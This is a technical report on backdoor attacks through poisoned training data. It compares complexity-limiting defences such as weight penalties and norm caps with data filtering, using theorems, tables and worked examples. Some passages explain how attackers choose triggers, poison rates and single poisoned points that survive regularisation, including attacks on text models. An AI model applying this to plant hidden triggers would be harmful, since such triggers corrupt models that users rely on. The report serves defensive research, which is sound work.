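# Defending against backdoors in training data: limiting model complexity compared with filtering the data

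## How a backdoor enters through training data, and how defences are scored

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns in training: when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs it behaves normally. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples a model learns from. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in neural networks in 2017, mostly in image classifiers, and work on defences has grown quickly since. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defence papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Some defences restrict the model so that it learns its task but not the hidden rule. Others search the training data for poisoned examples and remove them.

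### One plain case

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used a classifier that sorts pictures of traffic signs into five classes. They pasted a small square resembling a sticky note near the bottom of pictures of stop signs, changed the labels to "speed limit" and added the altered pictures to the training set. A network trained on this data classifies ordinary signs correctly, but classifies a stop sign with a note on it as a speed limit.

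A backdoor can form even when the training procedure works as intended. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total error over all the examples. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write that total as two sums, one over the clean examples and one over the poisoned ones, but the training algorithm treats all the examples the same way. Stop signs with the note are labelled "speed limit" and those without it are labelled "stop", so a network that reacts to the note gets a lower total error than one that ignores it.

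The attacker in this case can alter or add a fraction of the training examples, including their labels, but cannot change the training procedure or the finished model. The attacker could be a dishonest crowdworker or anyone who controls a source of the data. The defender picks the network, runs the training and can look at every example, but does not know whether any are poisoned, what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker wants. Some defences assume the defender also has a trusted set of examples known to be clean. This can be a large assumption. Chen and colleagues note that earlier defences needed 10,000 to 60,000 trusted examples for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose standard training set has 60,000.

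Downloading a model that is already compromised is a different problem, and was the original one. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, or takes one from an online repository, and checks only its accuracy on held-out data. An attacker who does the training can change the data, the training settings or the weights. The user cannot filter the training data or restrict the training run, so any defence must work on the finished model. Fine-tuning, where a user continues to train someone else's model on newly collected data, carries both risks.

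### Types of poisoning and the standard test attacks

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoors from two other kinds of data poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and targeted poisoning makes the model misread a few particular inputs that the attacker leaves unaltered. A routine accuracy test reveals indiscriminate poisoning but not a backdoor. Guo and colleagues report that, in the handwritten-digit version of the BadNets attack, poisoning 10% of the training set made the trigger work more than 99% of the time and lowered accuracy on normal digits by only 0.17 percentage points.

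Attacks also differ in whether they change labels. The stop-sign attack does, and anyone who looked at one of its poisoned pictures would see that the label was wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the chosen class, so every label stays correct. This limits how many pictures the attacker can poison. Abad and colleagues point out that poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, affects only 1% of the data. They also found that papers on defences mostly test against attacks that change labels, so there is less published evidence on clean-label attacks, which are harder to spot by eye.

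A few attacks recur throughout the literature:

- A BadNets patch overwrites a small fixed block of pixels.
- A blended pattern covers the whole picture faintly: each pixel becomes a weighted average of the original and the pattern, with perhaps 20% of the weight on the pattern.
- An inserted word is a fixed word or token that the attacker adds to a text.
- An inserted sentence works the same way with a whole sentence.
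- A syntax trigger is a grammatical structure into which the attacker paraphrases the text.
- A style trigger is a manner of writing, such as that of the Bible or of poetry.

Inserting trigger words or sentences makes a text less fluent, so software that scores fluency can often find them. Syntax and style triggers leave text that reads naturally, and they also make defences harder to score.

### Poison rate, attack success rate and clean accuracy

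The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% are the most common choices in the literature. The rate within the attacked class can be far higher than the overall rate, which matters for defences that examine one class at a time. For example, a dataset might have 50,000 pictures in ten equal classes. If an attacker relabels 500 pictures from the first nine classes as the tenth, the overall poison rate is 1%, but the tenth class now holds 5,500 pictures, of which about 9% are poisoned.

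A small number of poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which introduced blended patterns, reported an attack success rate above 97% with 115 poisoned samples and hardly any change in normal accuracy. If a comparable attacker had planted 1,150 samples, a filter that caught 90% of them would have left 115 behind. The share of poison that a filter finds is therefore not a sufficient score, and evaluators have to retrain the model on the filtered data and test whether the trigger still works.

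The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Guo and colleagues exclude test inputs that already belong to the chosen class, as does *BITE* (2022), a paper on attacks against text classifiers. They are excluded because even a model with no backdoor should classify a speed-limit sign with a sticky note on it as a speed limit. With ten classes of equal size, including such inputs would give that model an attack success rate of about 10%.

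Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. An evaluation of a defence has to report both clean accuracy and attack success rate. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an undefended model has an attack success rate of 98% and a clean accuracy of 94%, and that a defence reduces attack success to 10%. If clean accuracy is still 93%, the defence works. If it has fallen to 70%, the model has lost about a quarter of its correct answers, and the fall in attack success means little, because a damaged model responds less reliably to all inputs, including those with the trigger. In the extreme case, a model that gives every triggered input the same wrong answer, other than the attacker's target, has an attack success rate of zero and may be useless. Guo and colleagues therefore require any removal method to keep accuracy close to its old value while reducing attack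 success to near zero.

Some published defences do well on one measure and badly on the other. Abad and colleagues tested representative defences on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over several attacks and network designs. At a poison rate of 0.5%, AIBD had an attack success rate of 0.0% but a clean accuracy of only 3.5%, while BadExpert kept 81.0% clean accuracy but left attack success at 66.8%. Either defence would look good if only its better result were reported, and papers often omit one of the two measures. Papers at AI conferences reported attack success for about 65% of defences and clean accuracy for about 48%. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

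In runs of the same experiments with no poison, clean accuracy after defence ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%, depending on the method. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates how well several of them perform. Still, a defender who does not know whether the data are poisoned loses accuracy in either case.

### The floor under attack success

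A model with no backdoor sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer by mistake. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) defines a baseline for this as the share of triggered images that a clean model puts in the chosen class. No defence should be expected to push attack success much below this baseline.

The floor depends partly on the number of classes. In a task with two classes, every mistake on an input from the other class puts it in the attacker's class, so a model that misclassifies 6% of those inputs has a floor of 6% even if the trigger causes no mistakes. With 100 classes, mistakes are spread over many classes, so the floor is usually tiny. In the CIFAR-100 runs without poison, it was between 0% and 0.8%.

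In text it can be very large. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained each model once on clean data and once on poisoned data, then tested both versions on the same texts containing the trigger. The table shows some of their results, in per cent. SST-2 is a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, OLID and HateSpeech are datasets for detecting offensive language, and BERT and LSTM are two kinds of language model.

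| Trigger | Test set and model | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted word | SST-2, BERT | 8.9 | 100 | 91.1 |
| Syntax | OLID, BERT | 3.8 | 99.2 | 95.4 |
| Syntax | SST-2, BERT | 25.5 | 98.2 | 72.7 |
| Syntax | SST-2, LSTM | 47.6 | 93.1 | 45.5 |
| Poetry style | SST-2, BERT | 79.5 | 93.4 | 13.9 |
| Bible style | HateSpeech, BERT | 89.6 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

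In the last row, the poisoning had almost no effect, since the rewritten texts fooled a clean model nearly as often as a poisoned one. Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training set, and it can change the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. Unfamiliar text made up 21.1% of the SST-2 test set in poetry style, which explains only part of the success rate of near 80% on a clean model. To correct for this, they report the difference in the last column instead of the raw rate. If attack success is still 80% after a defence is applied, the defence has mostly failed when the trigger is an inserted word, but it may have removed the whole backdoor when the trigger is a style.

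Chance also affects the scores. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times at a poison rate of 0.5%, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. A single run at a low poison rate is therefore weak evidence, as is a test against an attacker who does not know about the defence. The field has a mixed record of testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get round a particular defence. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that defences are almost never tested this way, but by their own count about 58% are. Shared benchmarks do make results easier to compare. *BackdoorBench* (2024) runs 20 attacks against 32 defences at five poison rates, 11,492 pairings in all.

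### Model complexity, and the two groups of defences

Model complexity is how intricate a function the trained model can express. A straight line through a scatter of points is a simpler function than a curve that bends to pass through every point. Similarly, a classifier that responds to the shape and colour of signs is simpler than one that also makes an exception for sticky notes. Memorisation capacity is a formal measure of how much room a class of models has for such exceptions.

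The most obvious control on a model's complexity is its size, meaning the number of weights, but a large network can still settle on a simple function. Another control is the weight norm, which measures how large the weights are overall. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a model with just two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. Small weights make the output change gradually as the input changes, whereas large ones allow a small detail to flip the answer. Training for fewer steps also limits complexity, because the network has less opportunity to fit rare examples.

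Regularisation is any penalty or limit in training that favours simpler functions. In its most common form, the algorithm minimises the error on the training data plus a constant times the squared norm of the weights. The defender sets the constant. A value of zero imposes no restriction, and a very high value shrinks the weights so far that the model can learn neither the backdoor nor its task. Cinà and colleagues list stronger regularisation among the ways to limit the influence of poisoned examples, and cite work that extends the finding to backdoors.

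Complexity-limiting defences penalise large weights, use a smaller network, stop training early, cap how far any single example can move the weights, or prune parts of the network after training. All of them rely on the backdoor being harder to learn, or easier to remove, than the task itself. The defender does not need to identify any poisoned examples, but the model may lose accuracy on rare legitimate examples, because these are also exceptions, which a restricted model is less able to learn.

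Data-inspection defences assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones, either in the raw data or inside a trained network. The best known is activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues tested on the traffic signs. The defender removes or relabels the suspected examples and retrains without restricting the model. These defences can fail when a trigger's examples do not stand out.

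This report groups defences by whether the defender changes the model or the data, not by when they are applied. Pruning changes the model after training. Activation clustering is used to filter the data, but it requires first training a network on the suspect data. Cinà and colleagues classify it as model inspection, although its output is a list of suspect training examples.

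## Why spare capacity makes a backdoor possible

A model with a backdoor has to represent both its task and the attacker's rule. If the learner chooses from a class of models with no room for the attacker's rule, the attack fails no matter how the data is poisoned. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a measure of spare capacity, called memorisation capacity, and proves that a backdoor is possible exactly when this measure is above zero. The proof needs strong assumptions, and later work has relaxed several of them.

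### The attacker and the learner

Each input has one of two labels, + or −, and each label applies to at least 2% of the data. The learner chooses a model from a fixed set, such as all linear classifiers, using empirical risk minimisation, which means taking any model with the fewest errors on the training set. The set contains a model that labels every input correctly, so the fewest possible errors on clean data is zero.

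The attacker has a patch function, which adds the trigger to an input and must leave the input's true label unchanged. In Manoj and Blum's example, a spammer adds an invisible pixel or a special character to a spam email, which is still spam. Without this condition, the attacker could "trigger" a spam filter by replacing the spam with a legitimate email, which the filter would be right to let through.

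A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Two kinds of vector can be added to the input without changing the classifier's correct answers. A vector at right angles to the weights does not change the total. A vector shorter than the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, cannot move any example across the boundary.

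The attacker chooses a target label, a patch function that adds the trigger, and a number m. The attacker then applies the patch to m random examples of the other class, gives them the target label and puts them in the training set. For the attack to succeed, some model in the model class must fit the clean and poisoned examples together without error. The learned model must also give the target label to at least a fraction 1 − ε (the attack success rate) of triggered inputs from the other class, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the size of the clean set. Clean accuracy needs no separate condition, because a model with no errors on a large enough clean set will also do well on new clean inputs. Every poisoned example in this setting has a wrong label, so the theorems do not cover clean-label attacks.

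### Memorisation capacity

Let h be the correct rule. A class of models can memorise k irrelevant sets on top of h if there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs such that, however each set is labelled + or −, some model in the class gives every input in each set that set's label and agrees with h on ordinary data with probability 1. The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which this is possible.

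A model can switch the label of a whole set and still agree with h on all ordinary data only if ordinary data never fall in that set. The capacity is therefore the number of independent exceptions a model can make, without losing accuracy, where ordinary data never fall.

Manoj and Blum compare the memorisation capacity with an older measure, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class of models can label in every combination. For linear classifiers without an offset in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d. The memorisation capacity can never exceed the VC dimension, because a class with memorisation capacity k can label k points, one from each memorised set, in every combination. But it can be far smaller. The VC dimension depends only on the class of models, whereas the memorisation capacity also depends on the task and on where the data lie.

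Manoj and Blum connect capacity with attacks by counting only the sets that the attacker can reach. Each permitted trigger gives one such set, which contains all the inputs of the other class with that trigger added. They prove in Theorem 9 that a successful attack exists if the capacity counted this way is at least 1. In that case, some model fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so the learner will return a model with no errors on either. With enough examples of each kind, that model will also make few errors on new clean examples and on new poisoned ones, which are the triggered inputs that the attacker will present later.

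Theorem 10 is the converse: if the capacity is zero, no attack can succeed. Suppose one did. If ordinary data sometimes fell in the triggered set, the model would get nearly all of those inputs wrong and could not be as accurate on clean data as the attack requires. So ordinary data never fall there. The class therefore contains one model that labels the set correctly and another that labels it as the attacker wants, and both agree with h on ordinary data. That makes the triggered set a memorised set, so the capacity is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k different triggers at once, each with its own target label.

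### Three cases

The first case is a linear classifier with d weights, trained on data that span only s of the d dimensions, which gives it a capacity of at least d − s. For example, in a set of 784-pixel pictures, 100 pixels might be black, with a value of zero, in every clean picture. The classifier still has a weight for each of those pixels, but the clean pictures don't affect what those weights should be. An attacker who brightens one of these pixels in the poisoned pictures can therefore cause its weight to be set to any value. A defender could remove the spare capacity by deleting unused pixels before training, but the attacker's pixel no longer looks unused once the poisoned pictures are in the data.

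The capacity drops to zero when the data fill a solid convex region, such as a ball around the origin, so that examples can occur in every small part of it. Tilting a linear classifier's boundary even slightly changes the labels in a wedge of the region, and the tilted classifier gets the ordinary examples there wrong. No other linear classifier is as accurate as the correct one, so a backdoor would reduce accuracy on ordinary examples, even though the VC dimension is still d.

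More flexible models can have spare capacity even when the data fills the whole space. In the third case, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and a model may switch between + and − up to d times along the line. The correct rule switches s times. Making an exception of a single point takes two extra switches, one entering the point and one leaving it, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. If the correct rule switches once and a model may switch up to seven times, there is room for three exceptions. However, a backdoor built on one of these exceptions would need a strange trigger that turns every input of one class into the same number.

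Real data are probably closest to the first case. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) mentions unused pixels, images that occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, and table columns whose value never changes.

### Random triggers and small poison rates

When a model has many surplus dimensions, an attacker does not need to know which directions the data leave unused. In a space of many dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is almost at right angles to any small set of fixed directions. If clean data fill 10 of 10,000 dimensions, a random trigger of length 1 has a component of only about 0.03 (the square root of 10/10,000) within those ten. With a margin of 0.1, that component is too small to change any true label, and nearly all of the trigger lies in directions where clean data do not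 constrain the classifier's weights. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works with high probability once d is at least a constant times s log(s/δ)/γ², where d is the total number of dimensions, s is the number the data fill, δ is the allowed probability of failure and γ is the margin.

The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is a constant times (V + log(1/δ))/ε, where V is the VC dimension, 1 − ε is the target attack success rate and δ is the failure probability. This number doesn't depend on the size of the clean set. For a linear classifier with 100 weights, a target success rate of 95% and a failure probability of 1%, the formula without the constant gives about 2,100 poisoned examples. That is about 2% of a training set of 100,000 and 0.02% of one with ten million.

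A model with no training errors has to fit the poisoned examples, however small their share of the data. A learner that tolerates some errors might fail to fit a small group of them, so their share would matter.

Some evidence suggests a similar pattern in large models. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues in which poisoning language models of very different sizes took a nearly constant number of malicious documents. This fits the theorem's emphasis on the number of malicious examples, but does not confirm its explanation, because language models do not fit their training data without error.

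### What a limit on the weight norm can do

So far, the learner could use any model that fits the training data. Manoj and Blum's Theorem 6 shows what changes when the learner also limits the weight norm.

A linear classifier fits an example with margin 1 if its total is at least 1 for a + example and at most −1 for a − example. If γ is the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the clean data, the smallest weights that fit all the clean data with margin 1 have a norm of 1/γ. A defender who knows γ can therefore cap the norm at 1/γ and still fit all the clean data. By the theorem, if the trigger is no longer than γ and the training set contains enough clean and enough poisoned examples, no classifier within the cap fits them all with margin 1.

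To prove this, let the target label be + and suppose some weights under the cap fit everything. With enough examples, they would also fit nearly all new ones, so some − input would have a total of −1 or less, while its triggered version would have a total of 1 or more. The trigger would therefore raise the total by at least 2. A vector can raise the total by at most its length times the weight norm, so the norm must be at least 2 divided by the trigger's length. Under a cap of 1/γ, the trigger must then be at least 2γ long, which contradicts the limit of γ.

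The learner therefore cannot get the training error down to zero, as it could on clean data, and can conclude that something is wrong with the training set. This reveals the poisoning, but it does not show which examples are poisoned or, by itself, give the learner a clean model.

An example with three points illustrates this. The clean points are (1, 0), labelled +, and (−1, 0), labelled −. The attacker adds (−1, a), labelled +. This is the second clean point with a trigger of length a added in a direction in which the clean data do not vary. The classifier has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and no offset.

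Fitting either clean point with margin 1 requires w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights that fit only the clean points have norm 1. The poisoned point also requires −w₁ + a·w₂ ≥ 1, so w₂ must be at least 2/a. The smallest weights that fit all three points are (1, 2/a), with norm √(1 + 4/a²).

Suppose the defender caps the norm at 1.2. The learner can then no longer fit triggers shorter than about 3.02. What it does instead depends on how it measures error. A common choice is the hinge loss, which adds up how far each example falls short of margin 1. The table shows the result of minimising this loss under the cap.

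| Trigger length a | Smallest norm that fits all three points | Fits under a cap of 1.2? | Total for the triggered point in the best capped model | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.12 | No | −0.67 | − (correct) |
| 2 | 1.41 | No | 1.00 | + (attacker's) |
| 4 | 1.12 | Yes | 1.00 or more | + (attacker's) |

The cap prevents a full fit for the first two triggers but allows one for the third. For a = 2, the backdoor survives even without a full fit. The best weights under the cap are about (0.80, 0.90). They classify both clean points correctly, with totals of 0.80 and −0.80, but still put the triggered point in the + class. The model therefore has a backdoor, even though the defender sees a training error above zero and correct results on clean data.

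This can happen because only the sign of the total determines the answer, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the sign. A norm cap prevents the model from fitting the poison by a full margin of 1, but the model can still give the attacker's answer. For example, with a cap of 1 and a trigger of length 0.9, both within the theorem's limits, weights of (0.6, 0.8) get both clean points right and give the triggered point a total of 0.12.

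The exact level of the cap also matters. Take a = 2 again, with 100 copies of each clean point and still one poisoned point. Under a cap of 1.2, the best model gives the triggered point a total of 0.33, so one bad example in 201 is enough for a backdoor. Under a cap of 1, the total is −0.98 and the attack fails, because the model has no norm left after fitting the clean points and could fit the poisoned point only by doing worse on the other 200. A defender who has to guess γ could easily choose a cap that lets the attack succeed.

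### Data that no model fits perfectly

Annotators make mistakes and label categories overlap, so even the best model in a model class usually makes some errors on clean data. The warning in Theorem 6 is then much less useful, because the training error would be above zero even without poison. The defender would have to know how much error clean data normally produces.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, do not assume that the labels are perfectly learnable. Their learner estimates the probability of each label, and they derive upper and lower bounds on its error for clean and triggered inputs. The bounds depend on the poison rate, the length and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. They object that Manoj and Blum's capacity does not quantify how effective a given attack is. This is fair,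 because the capacity shows whether some attack can work, and two triggers of very different strength can both count towards it.

The two papers agree on unused directions. Wang and colleagues find that when the clean data lie in a subspace, an arbitrarily short trigger can be enough for a backdoor. In the three-point example, a very short trigger needs a very large weight, so a norm limit is best suited to stopping very short triggers.

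Most real data vary at least a little in every direction, so directions don't divide cleanly into used and unused. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied linear models with a norm penalty on two overlapping, bell-shaped clusters of data. They prove, for squared-error training, that the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which the clean data vary least. An unused direction is the extreme case, in which the clean data don't vary at all.

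Flynn and colleagues also found that a stronger trigger in training can make the attack weaker. They kept the test trigger fixed and varied the one in the poisoned training examples. As the training trigger got stronger, attack success rose and then fell. The three-point example shows why it falls. With a training trigger of length 4, the smallest fitting model puts a weight of only 0.5 on the trigger direction, so a test trigger of length 1 moves the total from −1 to −0.5, which doesn't change the predicted class. With a training trigger of length 0.5, the weight is 4, and the same test trigger moves the total to 3. An attacker can therefore stay under a norm cap by using a long trigger in training, but must then also use a long one at test time. The same rise and fall appeared in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 (a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100)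 with a 2×2-pixel patch and a poison rate of 5%. The proofs cover only linear models, and the paper does not propose a defence.

### Triggers that the defender did not expect

Manoj and Blum assume that the learner knows the set of possible triggers, which in Theorem 6 is every change no larger than the margin. Their result that filtering out poison and learning a robust model are nearly equivalent problems depends on the same kind of knowledge. A real defender rarely has this knowledge, and a sticky note on a stop sign may well change the image by more than the margin.

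Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier trained with a norm penalty. Training minimises half the squared weight norm plus C times the total hinge loss, so a small C means a strong penalty. If the attacker knows a direction that the clean data do not use, one poisoned point in that direction is guaranteed to work if its length exceeds 1/√C, which is 10 for C = 0.01. A long trigger helps the attacker because a point of length r needs a weight of only 1/r to reach margin 1, so a longer point incurs a smaller penalty. The resulting classifier gives the same answers on clean inputs as one trained without the poison. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the same vector that is large enough to outweigh the rest of the input.

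If there is no unused direction, a random one works with high probability, but the length of the poisoned point needed for the guarantee then grows with the size of the training set. In tests on image, text and tabular data, Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% attack success with much shorter poisoned points than the proofs require. They point out that Manoj and Blum's attack can need very many poisoned examples when the attacker wants a low error, while theirs needs only one. This does not contradict Theorem 6, which covers only short triggers and applies only when there are many poisoned examples. Peinemann and colleagues do not analyze detection, and a simple filter might catch a single example far longer than all the others.

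Another way to do without the known set is to choose the trigger at random. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) requires a defence to work against an attacker whose strategy must succeed for a randomly chosen trigger. Without limits on computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning. With such limits, it is strictly easier than learning, but impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which means disguising how a function computes its output. Rich model classes are therefore a problem for the defender here too, but the reason is that they support obfuscation, which memorisation capacity does not measure.

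### Which solution does training find?

The theorems are furthest from current practice when applied to deep networks. Manoj and Blum's proofs use the VC dimension to relate training error to error on new inputs, and they acknowledge in a footnote that such arguments cannot explain why neural networks generalise. Large networks can fit training sets with random labels, and a network that can fit any labelling of n examples has a VC dimension of at least n. The theorem would then require more poisoned examples than there are clean ones, but experiments show that far fewer are enough. The capacity of such a network is probably above zero, but that only establishes that a backdoored solution exists. Gradient descent, the usual training method, might not find it.

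Seddik and Seddik address part of this question by comparing two ways a network can learn. In lazy training, the network's internal features stay as they were at the start and only their final weighting changes, while in feature learning the features themselves adapt to the data. They solve exactly a small model consisting of a single neuron with a squared term, trained on bell-shaped clusters. The trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate scales as the poison rate to the power −1/2 for a lazy learner and −1/4 for a feature learner. An attacker who cuts the poison rate by a factor of 100 therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the lazy learner, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the feature learner.

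In the solvable model, the lazy learner is a linear classifier, so the two learners also differ in the functions they can represent. But Seddik and Seddik found the same gap when they trained a neural network both ways on synthetic data and three standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10. The training method does not change an architecture's size or VC dimension, so neither can explain this gap. Seddik and Seddik also note that Manoj and Blum's result does not yield a trade-off between poison rate and trigger strength.

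In Seddik and Seddik's analysis the share of poisoned data matters, whereas in Manoj and Blum's only the number of poisoned examples does. This is because Seddik and Seddik's learner minimises an average error over overlapping clusters and cannot fit everything, so a rarer trigger has less influence on it. Their theory therefore only partly explains the results on language models. If the training set grows 16-fold and the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the trigger must still be twice as strong under the quarter-power law.

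All of these classification results are for two classes. Flynn and colleagues list extending them to more classes, and extending their theory to deep networks, as future work.

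## Penalising large weights

Manoj and Blum's theorem on norm limits assumes a hard cap on the weight norm. Most training software instead offers a penalty on the norm, which still allows a large weight if it reduces the error enough. In neural networks, this penalty is usually called weight decay. It is only useful against backdoors if some penalty strength keeps the model from learning the attacker's rule and still lets it learn its task.

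### The training objective

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, looked for such a strength in simple classifiers. (The same researchers worked on the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*.) They write the quantity that training minimises as

clean loss + β × poisoned loss + λ × penalty

The two losses measure the error on the clean and the poisoned training examples, and the penalty is typically the squared weight norm. A larger λ means a stronger penalty. Peinemann and colleagues instead use C, which equals 1/λ, so a larger C means a weaker penalty.

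The factor β sets how much the poisoned examples count in training, from 0, where they are ignored, to 1, where they count as much as any other example, as in ordinary training on poisoned data. A real defender cannot set β, because that would require knowing which examples are poisoned. It is a tool for analysing how readily a given model learns the backdoor.

The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, for the model trained at each value of β. If the curve drops at a small β, the model learns the backdoor even when training gives the poisoned examples little weight. In a two-dimensional illustration, a strongly penalised classifier reached a low loss on triggered inputs only at β = 1, while a weakly penalised one did so at a much smaller β.

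### The backdoor learning slope

The steepness of the curve at β = 0 measures how fast a clean model starts to learn the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues call it the backdoor learning slope. In their derivation below, w stands for the best weights at a given β, and a gradient is the list of rates at which a loss changes with each weight.

1. The loss on triggered test inputs depends on β only through the weights. By the chain rule, the slope is the gradient of that loss multiplied by dw/dβ, the rate at which the best weights move as β rises.
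2. At the best weights, the gradient of the whole objective is zero, since otherwise a small change in the weights would lower it. This is true at every β, so gradient of clean loss + β × gradient of poisoned loss + λ × gradient of penalty = 0.
3. Differentiating this equation with respect to β gives: gradient of poisoned loss + H × dw/dβ = 0. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective, which describes how sharply the objective curves in each direction.
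4. Therefore dw/dβ = −H⁻¹ × gradient of poisoned loss.
5. Substituting this into step 1 gives: slope = −(gradient of test loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of poisoned loss).

The penalty enters through H. If it is half the squared norm, it adds λ to the curvature in every direction. At β = 0, the rest of the curvature comes from the clean data. In a direction that the clean data do not use, λ is the only curvature, so the weights move at a rate proportional to 1/λ, and a tenfold increase in λ cuts the movement to a tenth. In a direction where the clean data strongly constrain the weights, a moderate λ changes little. The penalty therefore has the most effect in the unused directions, where a backdoor can also move the weights most easily.

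The formula is closely related to influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017. An influence function estimates how the loss on one test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. The slope is the sum of these influences over all pairs of a poisoned training example and a triggered test example.

The raw slope is negative when the model is learning the backdoor, and it has no lower limit. To compare classifiers, Cinà and colleagues rescale it to θ = −(2/π) × arctan(slope), which lies between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means the model barely responds to the poison, and a value near 1 means it learns the backdoor very quickly.

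Cinà and colleagues also track how the weights change as β rises, using the weight norm, ρ, and a measure of the change in direction, ν. The second measure is (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the original weights and the new ones. It is 0 if the direction has not changed, 0.5 if the two are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Both measures are meant for convex learners, whose training objective has a single lowest value. In a deep network, the effect of a weight depends on its layer, so they leave that case to future work.

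### An example with twenty points

A variant of the earlier three-point example shows how these quantities behave. It has nine clean examples at (1, 0), labelled +, and nine at (−1, 0), labelled −. The attacker adds two examples at (−1, a), labelled +, which makes the poison rate 10%. The loss on each example is half the squared difference between the classifier's total and the label (1 or −1), and the penalty is half the squared norm. The last two columns show the total for a triggered input after full training on the poisoned data.

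| λ | Slope (a = 1) | Rescaled slope θ (a = 1) | Triggered total, a = 1 | Triggered total, a = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −7.98 | 0.92 | 0.37 (attacker's answer) | 0.79 (attacker's answer) |
| 10 | −0.73 | 0.40 | −0.29 (correct) | 0.12 (attacker's answer) |
| 100 | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.11 (correct) | −0.05 (correct) |

A trigger of length 1 fails once λ exceeds about 2.6. A trigger of length 2 fails only above λ = 18, and any trigger longer than about 2.8 works at every λ. As with the norm cap, a long enough trigger determines the sign of the total even when the weights are tiny.

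With a = 1, learning the backdoor also changes the weights less at λ = 10 than at λ = 1. At λ = 1, their norm rises from 0.95 to 1.53 and their direction changes noticeably (ν = 0.21). At λ = 10, the norm falls slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61, and ν is only 0.05.

In this example the classifier classifies every clean point correctly at any λ, so a strong penalty does not reduce accuracy. In real data, where classes overlap and depend on many weak features, a strong penalty can reduce it considerably.

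### Tests on simple classifiers

Cinà and colleagues tested three linear classifiers (a support vector machine, logistic regression and a ridge classifier), which differ mainly in how they measure error. They also tested a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can have curved boundaries. It classifies an input by its similarity to training examples, and a setting called γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Lowering γ extends each example's influence and makes the boundary smoother, so it is a second way to limit complexity.

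Each task had two classes, with 1,500 training images and 500 test images. Three pairs of classes came from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. For MNIST, the classifiers took pixels as input. For the other two datasets, they took features computed by AlexNet, a network already trained on other images.

The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images in most runs, and 1% or 20% in some. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the trigger was a patch in the lower right corner, measuring 3×3 pixels on MNIST and 8×8 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, it was a faint pattern over the whole image. To strengthen the attack, Cinà and colleagues doubled the patch's width and height or raised the pattern's maximum intensity from 10, which is almost imperceptible, to 75.

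The attack used a separate trigger for each class because it was meant to make the classifier mistake each class for the other. A given trigger adds roughly the same amount to a linear classifier's score for every input, so a single trigger cannot raise the scores of one class and lower those of the other. Using separate triggers made the attack more effective against linear models.

Weakly penalised classifiers learned the backdoor quickly, the most flexible ones even at low poison rates, while strongly penalised classifiers generally learned it slowly. In flexible classifiers, the loss on clean test images hardly changed even at high poison rates, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attack.

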